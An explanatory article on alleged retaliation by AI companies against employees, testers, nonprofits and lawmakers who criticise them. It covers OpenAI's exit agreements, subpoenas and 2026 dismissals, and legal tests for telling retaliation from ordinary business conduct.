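# Retaliation by AI companies against critical organizations and researchers

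## What could an AI company do to a critic?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, face criticism from their own employees, from researchers who test their products and from groups that campaign for regulation. Since about 2020, some of these critics have reported that a company punished them by firing them, putting at risk shares they had already earned, or serving them with costly legal demands. The companies mostly say they were managing staff, protecting secrets or fighting lawsuits as any business would. People seldom dispute the events themselves. They disagree about the motive, which is hard to establish because companies take nearly all the same actions, for routine reasons, against people who have never criticized them.

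Retaliation is harm that a company imposes on someone because they criticised it or reported a problem. An adverse action is the harm itself, whatever the motive, such as a dismissal, a lost account or an expensive demand for documents.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The four who worked at OpenAI at the time all withheld their names.

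### The critics, and what they need from the company

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin lists the people who hold these companies to account: staff who object from inside, investigative journalists, well-informed experts and advocates. The list could also include former staff and outside researchers who test models. These critics differ considerably in how much they depend on the company, and therefore in how much it can take away from them.

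Current staff depend on the company most, because it pays them, grants them shares that they earn over several years, and controls their access to the systems they worry about. Former staff are no longer paid, but they may still hold shares and may have signed contracts that bind them after they leave. Outside testers depend on the company for access to the model, without which they cannot study it.

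Advocacy groups need much less from AI companies. In November 2026, four nonprofits felt free to sue five AI developers at once, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported. But such groups depend on donations, and the AI industry is becoming a possible donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one board member with the company, doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its large reserves, and has subpoenaed nonprofit critics.

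Journalists depend on sources inside the company, and academics depend on access to the models and sometimes on industry money. The company has no authority over either group, but its leak investigations can affect journalists through their sources.

AI companies also depend on their staff. Wiblin argues that companies are afraid of their own employees concluding that they are "the bad guys", since that would make it harder to keep and hire good people. If he is right, a company that publicly punishes a critic risks losing employees and potential recruits.

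### The means

A company can use pay and contracts against current and former staff. Vested equity is shares or similar units that an employee has already earned, and a non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a person to speak ill of the company. Each is common on its own, but together they let a company make departing employees choose between keeping pay they have earned and being free to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, put about $2 million of vested equity at risk by declining to sign such a clause, according to AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. That was 85% of his family's net worth at the time.

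**Dismissal.** A company can dismiss only critics it employs, who then lose their salary, any unvested shares and the chance to raise concerns internally. A dismissal may also frighten the colleagues who stay. An investigation often comes first and can be intrusive. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers in September 2026 to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them about a week later. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Employees of AI companies hold valuable secrets that the companies have good reason to guard, so an employee may see a conversation with an outsider as safety work while the company sees it as a leak.

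**Legal demands.** A company can use legal demands against a wider range of critics than any other means, because the targets need not have worked for it or used its products. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. In the United States, a lawyer in a lawsuit can issue one without a judge's prior approval and can send it to a nonparty, a person or organization on neither side of the case.

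An AI company can subpoena a critic that is not a party to its lawsuit, as OpenAI did with Encode, a small nonprofit that works on AI policy. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a written argument that an outsider submits to inform a court, supporting some of Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, a blogger strongly critical of the company's tactics, reprints the requests and both sides' posts about them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the organization had three full-time employees, that it objected and declined to hand over its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said that lawyers ordinarily negotiate such requests down. Even if they do, the recipient may still have to find a lawyer, search its files and lose weeks of work.

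A company can also sue any critic, or threaten to, although it needs some legal claim to bring.

**Account enforcement.** A company can suspend an account that breaks its terms of service, the rules a customer accepts in order to use a product. Red teamers test a model by trying to make it fail or misbehave, so that someone can find and fix the faults. The risk of suspension matters most to them because they have to provoke the behaviour that the rules exist to prevent.

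Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, found that the terms for popular models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited researchers from testing them. Enforcement varied, companies often disclosed little about how they enforced the rules, and suspended researchers often had no formal way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues added that the risk of suspension alone may deter researchers who need the same account for other work. They proposed a safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue or suspend researchers who test its models in good faith and under stated rules.

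Most account enforcement is unrelated to criticism. For example, Tom's Guide reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had cut off biology researchers who got around its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, although Anthropic could not tell whether they meant any harm (*Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*).

**Early or deeper access.** Most outside researchers reach a model through the public API (application programming interface), which lets a paying customer's software send requests to the model. Customers need no invitation, but they see only the released product with its safeguards on. The company gives privileged access to testers it picks, who may get a model before release or see internal records that no customer sees. The Journal reported that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit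 that evaluates AI risks, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, while telling its own employees to withhold some matters such as model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

A company that dislikes what a tester publishes could suspend the tester's API account or stop inviting them to evaluate its models. A suspension leaves evidence, usually a notice that the tester can show to others. If the invitations stop, the company does not have to give a reason, and it may never have promised any more of them. The tester may not know whether the report was the cause, and may prefer not to complain in case the company invites them again.

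**Political spending.** Election spending affects lawmakers and candidates directly, and affects advocacy groups only through them. The case that drew the most attention involved Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who proposed legislation to regulate AI and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include investors in OpenAI, spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him, according to Fortune (2026), and Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators. He finished second in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

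The spending against Bores is a poor example of money crushing a critic, though. Groups linked to Anthropic spent millions supporting him, and WYSU (2026) put the combined total for and against him at more than $23 million. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that he had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Lasher had not drawn the same attacks. The spending against Bores may have made him better known, and it did not stop a supporter of regulation from winning the nomination. It is harder to know whether the spending has frightened legislators elsewhere. The money against him also came from investors and political groups, so it is less clearly a company's act than a dismissal is.

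The table sets the critics against the means. "Indirectly" marks a means that works through someone else.

| Critic | Pay and contracts | Dismissal | Legal demands | Account enforcement | Privileged access | Political spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Former staff | Yes | No | Yes | If they test models | If they test models | No |
| Outside testers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
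| Advocacy groups | No | No | Yes | If they test models | If they test models | Indirectly |
| Journalists | No | Indirectly, through sources | Yes | If they test models | Sometimes | No |
| Academics | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawmakers and candidates | No | No | Rarely | No | No | Yes |

### The main episodes, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: Timnit Gebru, an AI-ethics researcher, leaves Google after executives block publication of her work on the risks of large language models.
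- Early 2024: OpenAI, which The New York Times is suing, argues in court that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.
- 2024: Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, takes concerns about the company's image generator to US regulators and the Senate; AIWI lists him as still at Microsoft.
- April 2024: OpenAI fires the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputes, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls.
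- May 2024: The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements become public after Kokotajlo's departure.
- 2025: OpenAI subpoenas at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, by the count in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).
- February 2026: Unnamed insiders report that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press.
- June 2026: Bores loses his primary after heavy spending by AI-linked groups on both sides.
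- 1 October 2026: OpenAI fires the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

### What counts as documented

An episode counts as documented if it is supported by a contract, a court document, a statement by the company, or a first-hand account from a named person.

The dismissals of October 2026 meet the standard in two ways. Korbak wrote under his own name that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed his post in full. OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, attributes the dismissals to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Together, the post and the statement establish that OpenAI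 fired the three and what reason each side gives, but not the true reason. Wang also wrote that people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Her post is a named account of what she had heard from others, which is weaker evidence than an account of her own exit meeting. The rumours are not evidence of what she or her colleagues did.

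Anonymous accounts in the press are harder to assess. AIWI has published 22 whistleblower cases, 16 of them anonymous and drawn from news reports, and says it did not contact the companies to corroborate them. A careful newspaper may know its source's identity and may have seen documents it cannot print, so an anonymous report is stronger evidence than gossip. But readers cannot check it, and the company cannot answer it in detail. The report about OpenAI's leak-tracing tool is anonymously sourced, so it deserves less weight than the exit agreements or the subpoenas, whose wording anyone can read.

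The standard also captures some kinds of harm better than others. Contracts and subpoenas leave written records, and a dismissal usually leaves at least a date and two accounts of what happened. But a company can also punish a critic by not inviting them to test its next model, which leaves no record. A record of documented episodes will therefore probably undercount the quieter forms of punishment, and nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much.

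## How can retaliation be told from ordinary business conduct?

Over more than fifty years, American judges have developed ways to infer whether an employer punished an employee for complaining when the employer won't admit that motive. Much of their method also applies to AI companies accused of retaliating against critics.

### What an employee has to prove

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work, which also forbid employers to punish people for using them. According to the EEOC's *Questions and Answers* on retaliation, a claim has three elements:

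- The person did something the law protects, such as complaining about discrimination.
- The employer took a "materially adverse" action.
- The protected act caused the adverse action.

The employee has to show that retaliation is more likely than not. The employer does not have to disprove it.

The leading case on how much harm counts as retaliation is the Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). Sheila White, the only woman in her department at a railway yard, complained about her supervisor in 1997. The railway disciplined him but also moved White from driving a forklift to heavier, dirtier track work. After she went to the EEOC, it suspended her without pay for 37 days for insubordination, then decided she hadn't been insubordinate and gave her back pay.

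The railway argued that neither action counted, because the track work fell within her job description and she had got her money back. The Court disagreed, holding that an action is serious enough if it might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining, even if it doesn't concern the job. The justices wrote that leaving an employee out of lunch is normally trivial, but that leaving her out of a weekly training lunch that helps her career might not be. Excluding a researcher from an AI company's early-access programme is more like the second case, at least if her work depends on it.

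The causal link is usually the hardest element to prove. Under these laws, someone suing a private employer must show that it would not have acted "but for" a retaliatory motive, though that motive need not be the only cause. In its full 2016 guidance, the EEOC repeats the Supreme Court's example of a man poisoned while weakened by several diseases. The poison is a cause of his death if he would have lived without it, even if the diseases played a part. Similarly, dismissing an employee who broke a rule can be retaliation if the employer would have overlooked the breach in someone who had not complained.

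Judges often look for the motive with a three-step method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* explains how it works in discrimination cases. First, the employee shows basic facts that raise a suspicion. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for what it did, but doesn't yet have to prove it. Finally, the employee must show that this reason is a pretext that hides the real one. Courts also use the method for retaliation claims, as in a New York case described in Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*.

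Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thinks the last step, which makes employees disprove the stated reason, demands more than the statute does. Some appeals courts also let employees rely on a "convincing mosaic", a body of circumstantial evidence that a jury could find persuasive as a whole.

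In December 2025 one of those courts revived the claim of a deputy sheriff who said his department had fired him for complaining of racial harassment. The department said it fired him for misusing a patrol car. The trial judge had considered only whether he could show that this reason was false and a cover for retaliation, and the appeals court told the judge to weigh all the evidence. The Supreme Court has so far declined to reconsider *McDonnell Douglas*. Most recently, in May 2026, it turned down a case on the method's "continued viability", according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026).

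The mosaic approach works better for cases involving AI companies, because the company's stated reason will often be true. A red teamer, for example, may well have broken the terms of service. The question is then whether the company would have enforced those terms against a tester who had published praise.

All these rules protect employees, including applicants and former staff, and the laws the EEOC enforces protect them only when they complain about discrimination. An engineer who warns that a model is dangerous would need protection from other whistleblower statutes. A nonprofit or an independent tester is not an employee, and a company is usually free to stop dealing with a customer it dislikes. For outsiders, the law offers only an analogy, in which criticism takes the place of the protected act. A company could retaliate against an outsider, in the ordinary sense of the word, without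 breaking any law. The public also usually has to judge without the company's emails, which a court can order it to produce.

### Intent and effect

A company retaliates when it punishes a critic because of the criticism, even if it feels no hostility. For example, it might drop a tester only because negative reports reduce its sales.

The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray sued the Swiss bank UBS over his dismissal under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing at publicly traded companies. He won at trial, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court took that phrase to mean something like animus, or ill will, and unanimously held that he didn't have to prove it. He still had to prove that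 his whistleblowing was a contributing factor in his dismissal. Once an employee proves this, the employer can win only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the whistleblowing.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), the decision keeps intent in the law but removes the need to prove animus. The law firm says about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard.

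Murray still lost his verdict. The trial judge had told jurors that whistleblowing could be a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In February 2025 the appeals court ruled that this was too loose, because a contributing factor must actually help cause the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). Murray argued that the appeals court's rule would keep whistleblowers from relying on evidence such as close timing and the employer's knowledge (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), but the Supreme Court declined to hear his case again that November.

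That fear looks overstated. The appeals court was describing what an employee must prove, and timing can still help prove it. But the court's distinction is useful for AI companies. Criticism may tend to annoy them, but that does not establish that it caused a particular suspension or subpoena.

An action can deter criticism without anyone meaning it to. The *Burlington* standard is based on how a reasonable person would react to the harm, whatever the employer wanted. For example, the risk of suspension under a company's terms of service, which Longpre and colleagues describe, may put off testers even if the company wrote the terms with only fraudsters in mind. A company can also mean to silence someone and fail. The EEOC treats an action as potential retaliation if it would be likely to deter people, even when the employee keeps complaining.

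Critics' fear is good evidence that a company's conduct deters criticism, but poor evidence that the company intended this. The deterrence matters even if it is accidental, because the public loses the same information when a tester is silenced. But the remedy depends on the motive, since clearer rules may fix an accidental deterrent, while a company that wants to punish people can often do so within clear rules.

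### Seven questions to ask of any case

The EEOC's guidance and the cases it cites suggest most of these questions, which work for outsiders as well as employees:

1. Did the company know of the criticism when it acted?
2. How soon after the criticism did it act?
3. Did it treat comparable people who had not criticised it in the same way?
4. Does the action fit a written policy?
5. Is the action wider than its stated purpose needs?
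6. Did the company's explanation change?
7. Did the company reverse the action once it became public?

An action cannot be retaliation for criticism if nobody who influenced the decision knew of the criticism. Even a decision-maker who had never heard of it may have been steered by a manager who resented it. If software suspended an account and no employee had any say, the criticism was probably not the cause. Knowledge alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because a company will quickly learn of a widely read report on a leading model whether or not it goes on to retaliate.

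**Timing** is the clue people notice first. The EEOC says that close timing often establishes the causal link, but a long gap doesn't rule retaliation out, because the chance to retaliate may come later. One jury found that a hospital had fired a doctor over a lawsuit he filed five years earlier, and an appeals court let the finding stand. Others had not been disciplined for the conduct the hospital gave as its reason for firing him, and one of the decision-makers had threatened him years before.

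Close timing can also have innocent causes. An employee who expects to be dismissed may speak out first. A tester's report may describe prompts that broke the company's rules, so publishing it alerts the company to a breach it would have punished anyone for.

The most informative of the seven questions is whether the company treats non-critics the same way. In an example from the EEOC, a store dismisses a saleswoman with an excellent record shortly after learning that she gave evidence for a colleague. The store says she failed to give 48 hours' notice of a shift swap. If her colleagues commonly swapped shifts on the same day without trouble, the rule looks like an excuse. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for an AI company because they don't know who else broke the same rule. Even if they had a list of names, the cases might differ in ways that matter, such as how dangerous the requests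 to the model were.

A written policy counts in the company's favour if it existed before the criticism and the company follows it consistently. The EEOC says that complaining doesn't protect an employee from discipline for misconduct. A policy means much less if it is so broad that nearly everyone breaks it, because the company can then choose whom to punish. The lack of a policy is also weak evidence, especially at a young company that makes up its rules as problems arise.

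**Breadth** can reveal a hidden motive when an action goes further than its stated purpose requires. The EEOC cites a case in which union officials read the union's legal bills aloud at meetings, naming the workers who had filed discrimination charges against it. The officials said they needed members to approve the spending, but a court thought the reading might have been retaliatory because approval didn't require that much detail. The same reasoning applies when an AI company demands more documents than its lawsuit seems to need, or closes all of a tester's accounts over a single prompt. But lawyers routinely ask for more than they expect to get, and investigators may not know at the start what they are looking for.

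When a company changes its explanation, the change suggests that the first one was not the real reason. In one case the employer first called a dismissal a staff cut, then a mutual decision, then a response to a policy violation, and the court held that this could show pretext. A change can be innocent if the company has learned something new. A company may also give a false explanation to hide something other than retaliation, such as an embarrassing mistake. A consistent explanation is only weak evidence against retaliation, since a careful company will agree on its wording in advance and stick to it.

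A quick **reversal** may mean that the company could not defend what it did, but it may equally mean that the company corrected an honest error or gave in to bad publicity over a reasonable decision. A reversal also does not undo the harm. White got her back pay, but she and her family had lived for 37 days without her wages, not knowing when or whether she would return to work, and the Supreme Court thought that such a suspension could deter others from complaining.

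Several clues together can be persuasive when none would be alone, but they are often not independent. A company acting in haste may both move soon after a report and explain itself badly. Someone who counts the timing and the poor explanation as two separate signs of retaliation will be too confident.

### A worked example: the suspended tester

Suppose a tester publishes a critical report on a company's model, and within a week the company suspends the tester's account. Every number in this example is invented. Assume that:

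- before the suspension, there was a 2% chance that this company would retaliate against such a report;
- if it does retaliate, there is a 50% chance that it does so by suspending the account within the week;
- ordinary enforcement suspends 0.5% of comparable testers in any week.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 testers in the same position, the company would retaliate against 200 (2%), suspending 100 of them within the week. It would also suspend 49 of the other 9,800 (0.5%) through ordinary enforcement. Retaliation would therefore account for 100 of the 149 suspensions, or about 67%.

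If ordinary enforcement were stricter and suspended 5% of comparable testers a week, it would suspend 490 of the 9,800. Only 100 of the 590 suspensions, or about 17%, would be retaliation.

| | Ordinary rate 0.5% a week | Ordinary rate 5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended in retaliation | 100 | 100 |
| Suspended in ordinary enforcement | 49 | 490 |
| All suspensions | 149 | 590 |
| Chance that a given suspension is retaliation | 67% | 17% |

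The same sum in one line, for the lower rate, is:

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.01 ÷ 0.0149 ≈ 0.67

In both cases, the tester sees a critical report followed by a suspension within the week, and the company is equally willing to retaliate. The answer changes because of the base rate, which is how often comparable people who did not criticise the company are suspended. On these assumptions, retaliation stops being the likelier explanation once ordinary enforcement suspends more than about 1% of comparable testers a week.

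AI companies seldom publish that rate, and the rate for all customers would be far too low to use instead, because most customers never try to make a model misbehave. If a company suspended 5% of testers a week but only 0.05% of all customers, using the second figure in the calculation would put the probability of retaliation at 95% instead of the correct 17%.

The 2% starting estimate is also a guess. Someone who trusts the company less and starts at 10% would get 53% rather than 17% with the stricter enforcement. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the same suspension was retaliation because one trusted the company less to begin with.

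More evidence can narrow the gap between them. Suppose the company now gives two conflicting explanations, and that companies do this in 40% of retaliatory suspensions but only 10% of ordinary ones. With the stricter enforcement, 40 of the 100 retaliatory suspensions and 49 of the 490 ordinary ones would involve conflicting explanations. This one clue therefore raises the chance of retaliation substantially, from 17% to about 45%, but retaliation is still less likely than not.

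### Four grades

The evidence in a case can support one of four conclusions about the company's motive:

- **Established.** A contract, an internal document, an admission or a court's finding shows that the company imposed the harm, or made it a condition, because of criticism. Nobody has to infer the motive from timing.
- **Probable.** Retaliation is more likely than not. Close timing is not enough for this grade. It also takes a clue that ordinary conduct would seldom produce, such as milder treatment of non-critics or an explanation that turns out to be false.
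- **Ambiguous.** The evidence fits both retaliation and a routine reason, or there is too little of it to choose. A suspension soon after a critical report belongs here if nobody outside the company knows the base rate.
- **Ordinary conduct.** A routine reason explains the action better. For example, the company treated non-critics the same way, or the people who made the decision did not know of the criticism.

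The grades concern only motive, so a well-documented event can still be ambiguous, and ordinary conduct can frighten critics into silence. A single episode may also need more than one grade, because a company might have a good reason to demand some documents from a critic but not the rest.

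## Did OpenAI's exit agreements penalise criticism by former staff?

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees in its exit papers that they had to sign a release to keep shares they had already earned. By 2024 the release also forbade them to speak ill of the company. OpenAI dropped the policy within a week of a press report about it, and says it never took anyone's shares. Former staff leaked the papers, so outsiders can read the demand itself instead of inferring it from the timing of events.

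### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are shares in a holding company that handles employees' equity. The units often made up most of an employee's expected pay, according to Vox, the news site that broke the story. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff could sell their units only when the company arranged a tender offer, an occasional sale open to current and former employees.

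OpenAI (2024) gave people who resigned two documents. The first was a short letter confirming the resignation. In it, the company told anyone with vested units that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over the job, and many employers ask for one. The second, the General Release, contained that promise and several others, and became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.

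| Term of the General Release | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| Payment | Keeping the vested units, and nothing more |
| Non-disparagement | Making no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, if "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation |
| Secrecy | Keeping the contract's terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or immediate family |
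| Breach | Paying all of OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and returning the units |
| Disputes | Private arbitration in San Francisco, with the loser normally paying the winner's legal fees |

The non-disparagement clause had no end date, so in effect it lasted for life. It also had no exception for true statements. Defamatory remarks have to be false, but the clause also listed "disparaging" and "derogatory" remarks, so accurate criticism could have violated it.

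The contract still allowed former staff to obey a court order, exercise labour rights that no contract can remove, and give information to government agencies. But they could not safely tell a journalist or a conference audience that OpenAI was careless.

An employee who refused to sign could therefore lose the units at once, and one who signed but later criticised the company could lose them if OpenAI proved the breach.

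The holding company's own documents, which Vox also obtained, gave OpenAI further powers. It could reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and it could decide who took part in tender offers. Being excluded from those offers matters because units that someone can't sell are worth little to them, perhaps for years.

OpenAI used these terms to press people to sign. When one employee asked for an extra week to review the papers, a representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that this was "true for everyone". After a third refused to sign and went to a lawyer, the company warned him in new papers that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Most former employees gave in, according to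 Vox.

### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement, putting at risk the units that made up most of his family's wealth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined, but he took on no new duties. He left believing he had given up the units.

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported the exit terms in Vox. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, had both resigned that week, and outsiders were asking why former staff said so little. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that the contract forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the contract existed would break it. The General Release is slightly narrower, since it requires secrecy about the contract's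 terms and doesn't mention its existence. But a former employee could hardly explain their silence without disclosing a term.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if people didn't sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

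Piper published the documents on 22 May, along with the names of the executives who had signed them. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter as general counsel, together with Diane Yoon, the head of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was named on the General Release. Altman had signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his.

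Altman's signature shows that he approved the company's power to take equity, but not that he knew how the company used it. Chief executives sign long documents that lawyers draft, and he may not have read the passage or understood what it allowed. His claim that he did not know is possible, though OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got into the documents without his knowledge.

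Kwon would find it harder to plead ignorance, because the exit letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. He told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted. If his account is right, OpenAI knew of the problem in April. It may have been preparing a correction, as Kwon said, but former employees learned of one only after the press had the story.

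### Whom OpenAI released

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the terms against recruiting its staff. It also told the press that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual clauses, in which the company and the employee each promise not to disparage the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The exception is defensible, since people with mutual agreements might not want to lose the company's promise. But companies probably offer such terms mostly to senior people, who may know the most about how the company is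 run.

Even the former employees whom OpenAI released could not always be sure what they were free to say. In some emails, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In others, it released the person from the non-disparagement and recruitment terms but did not mention secrecy. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce his release but realised that the secrecy clause might still forbid it. He asked the company for permission, and it agreed.

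That account comes from the discussion below *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed exit agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. It also invites former staff who were free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The low count is weak evidence that OpenAI had left people out of the releases, because some of those released may not have seen the post or may not have wanted to discuss their contracts in public.

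On 31 July, OpenAI wrote to five senators who had asked about its policies. It again pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a letter of their own, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) described the same letter as saying that OpenAI had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. Bloomberg's narrower account matches what the company had said in May and is probably right.

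### Whether anyone lost equity

OpenAI says it has never taken vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. Vox reviewed hundreds of pages of leaked papers and reported several threats but no cancellation. If the company's statement is accurate, Kokotajlo kept his units after all.

It is less clear whether OpenAI ever shut anyone out of a tender offer. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addresses people who had joined a competitor, but not people who had refused to sign. The five senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any power to keep critics out of share sales. The company replied by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity. It may well not have intended to exclude anyone, since doing so after Altman's apology would have been publicly embarrassing. But former employees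 who still held units in the summer of 2024 had no clear promise that they could sell them.

### How much criticism the clause prevented

Hundreds of people may have signed, but not all of them necessarily withheld criticism. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead research at METR, gave the most detailed account of how the clause affected a signatory. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that financial penalties had never influenced her decisions, and that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers had since advised her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

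Barnes did think that signing had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. But she thought other pressures did more to discourage criticism:

- Confidentiality agreements, which already cover anything a person saw inside the company. On her account, a non-disparagement clause adds something only when the criticism rests on public information.
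- The companies' informal power, such as less interest in working with a critic, or harsher treatment of the critic's friends who still work there.
- The wish of many researchers to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

In its reversal, OpenAI gave up its power to punish general criticism, but former staff still owed it confidentiality. In the General Release, OpenAI defined secret information to include its staffing, practices and operational procedures, which a former employee would want to describe when warning about poor safety work.

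Barnes's experience may not be typical. She had already sold her equity, while others had millions of dollars at stake, and those who felt most constrained by the contract would have been the least likely to discuss it publicly. People also disagree about how much the contract forbade. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treats a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might reduce the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was meant only to stop people from taking the company's business contacts. Hilton's reading fits the text better, because the clause refers to relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. Even on his reading, the contract still contained a separate, broad ban on disparagement.

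### The open letter

Less than two weeks after the memo, Kokotajlo helped organise the "right to warn" letter of 4 June 2024, in which current and former staff of AI companies said they feared retaliation. They asked companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay; to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The first request was aimed at terms like OpenAI's. The last would go much further, because it would limit the ordinary duty of confidentiality that Barnes considered the bigger obstacle.

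According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories may have offered so few details because of their agreements.

Microsoft later changed its account. Warren and Trahan wrote that the company had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, and had admitted this only after Kokotajlo's complaint and questions from the press. This one case doesn't show that other former employees were holding back anything as concrete. But it is a fair example of what the public might not learn, since the people who knew about the test were bound by contracts and Microsoft at first denied it.

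### The complaint to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to its staff. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. Their letter to its chair, which Warren and Trahan quote, contains four allegations:

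- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves violated securities law.
- Staff had to waive money that Congress intended as a reward for whistleblowers.

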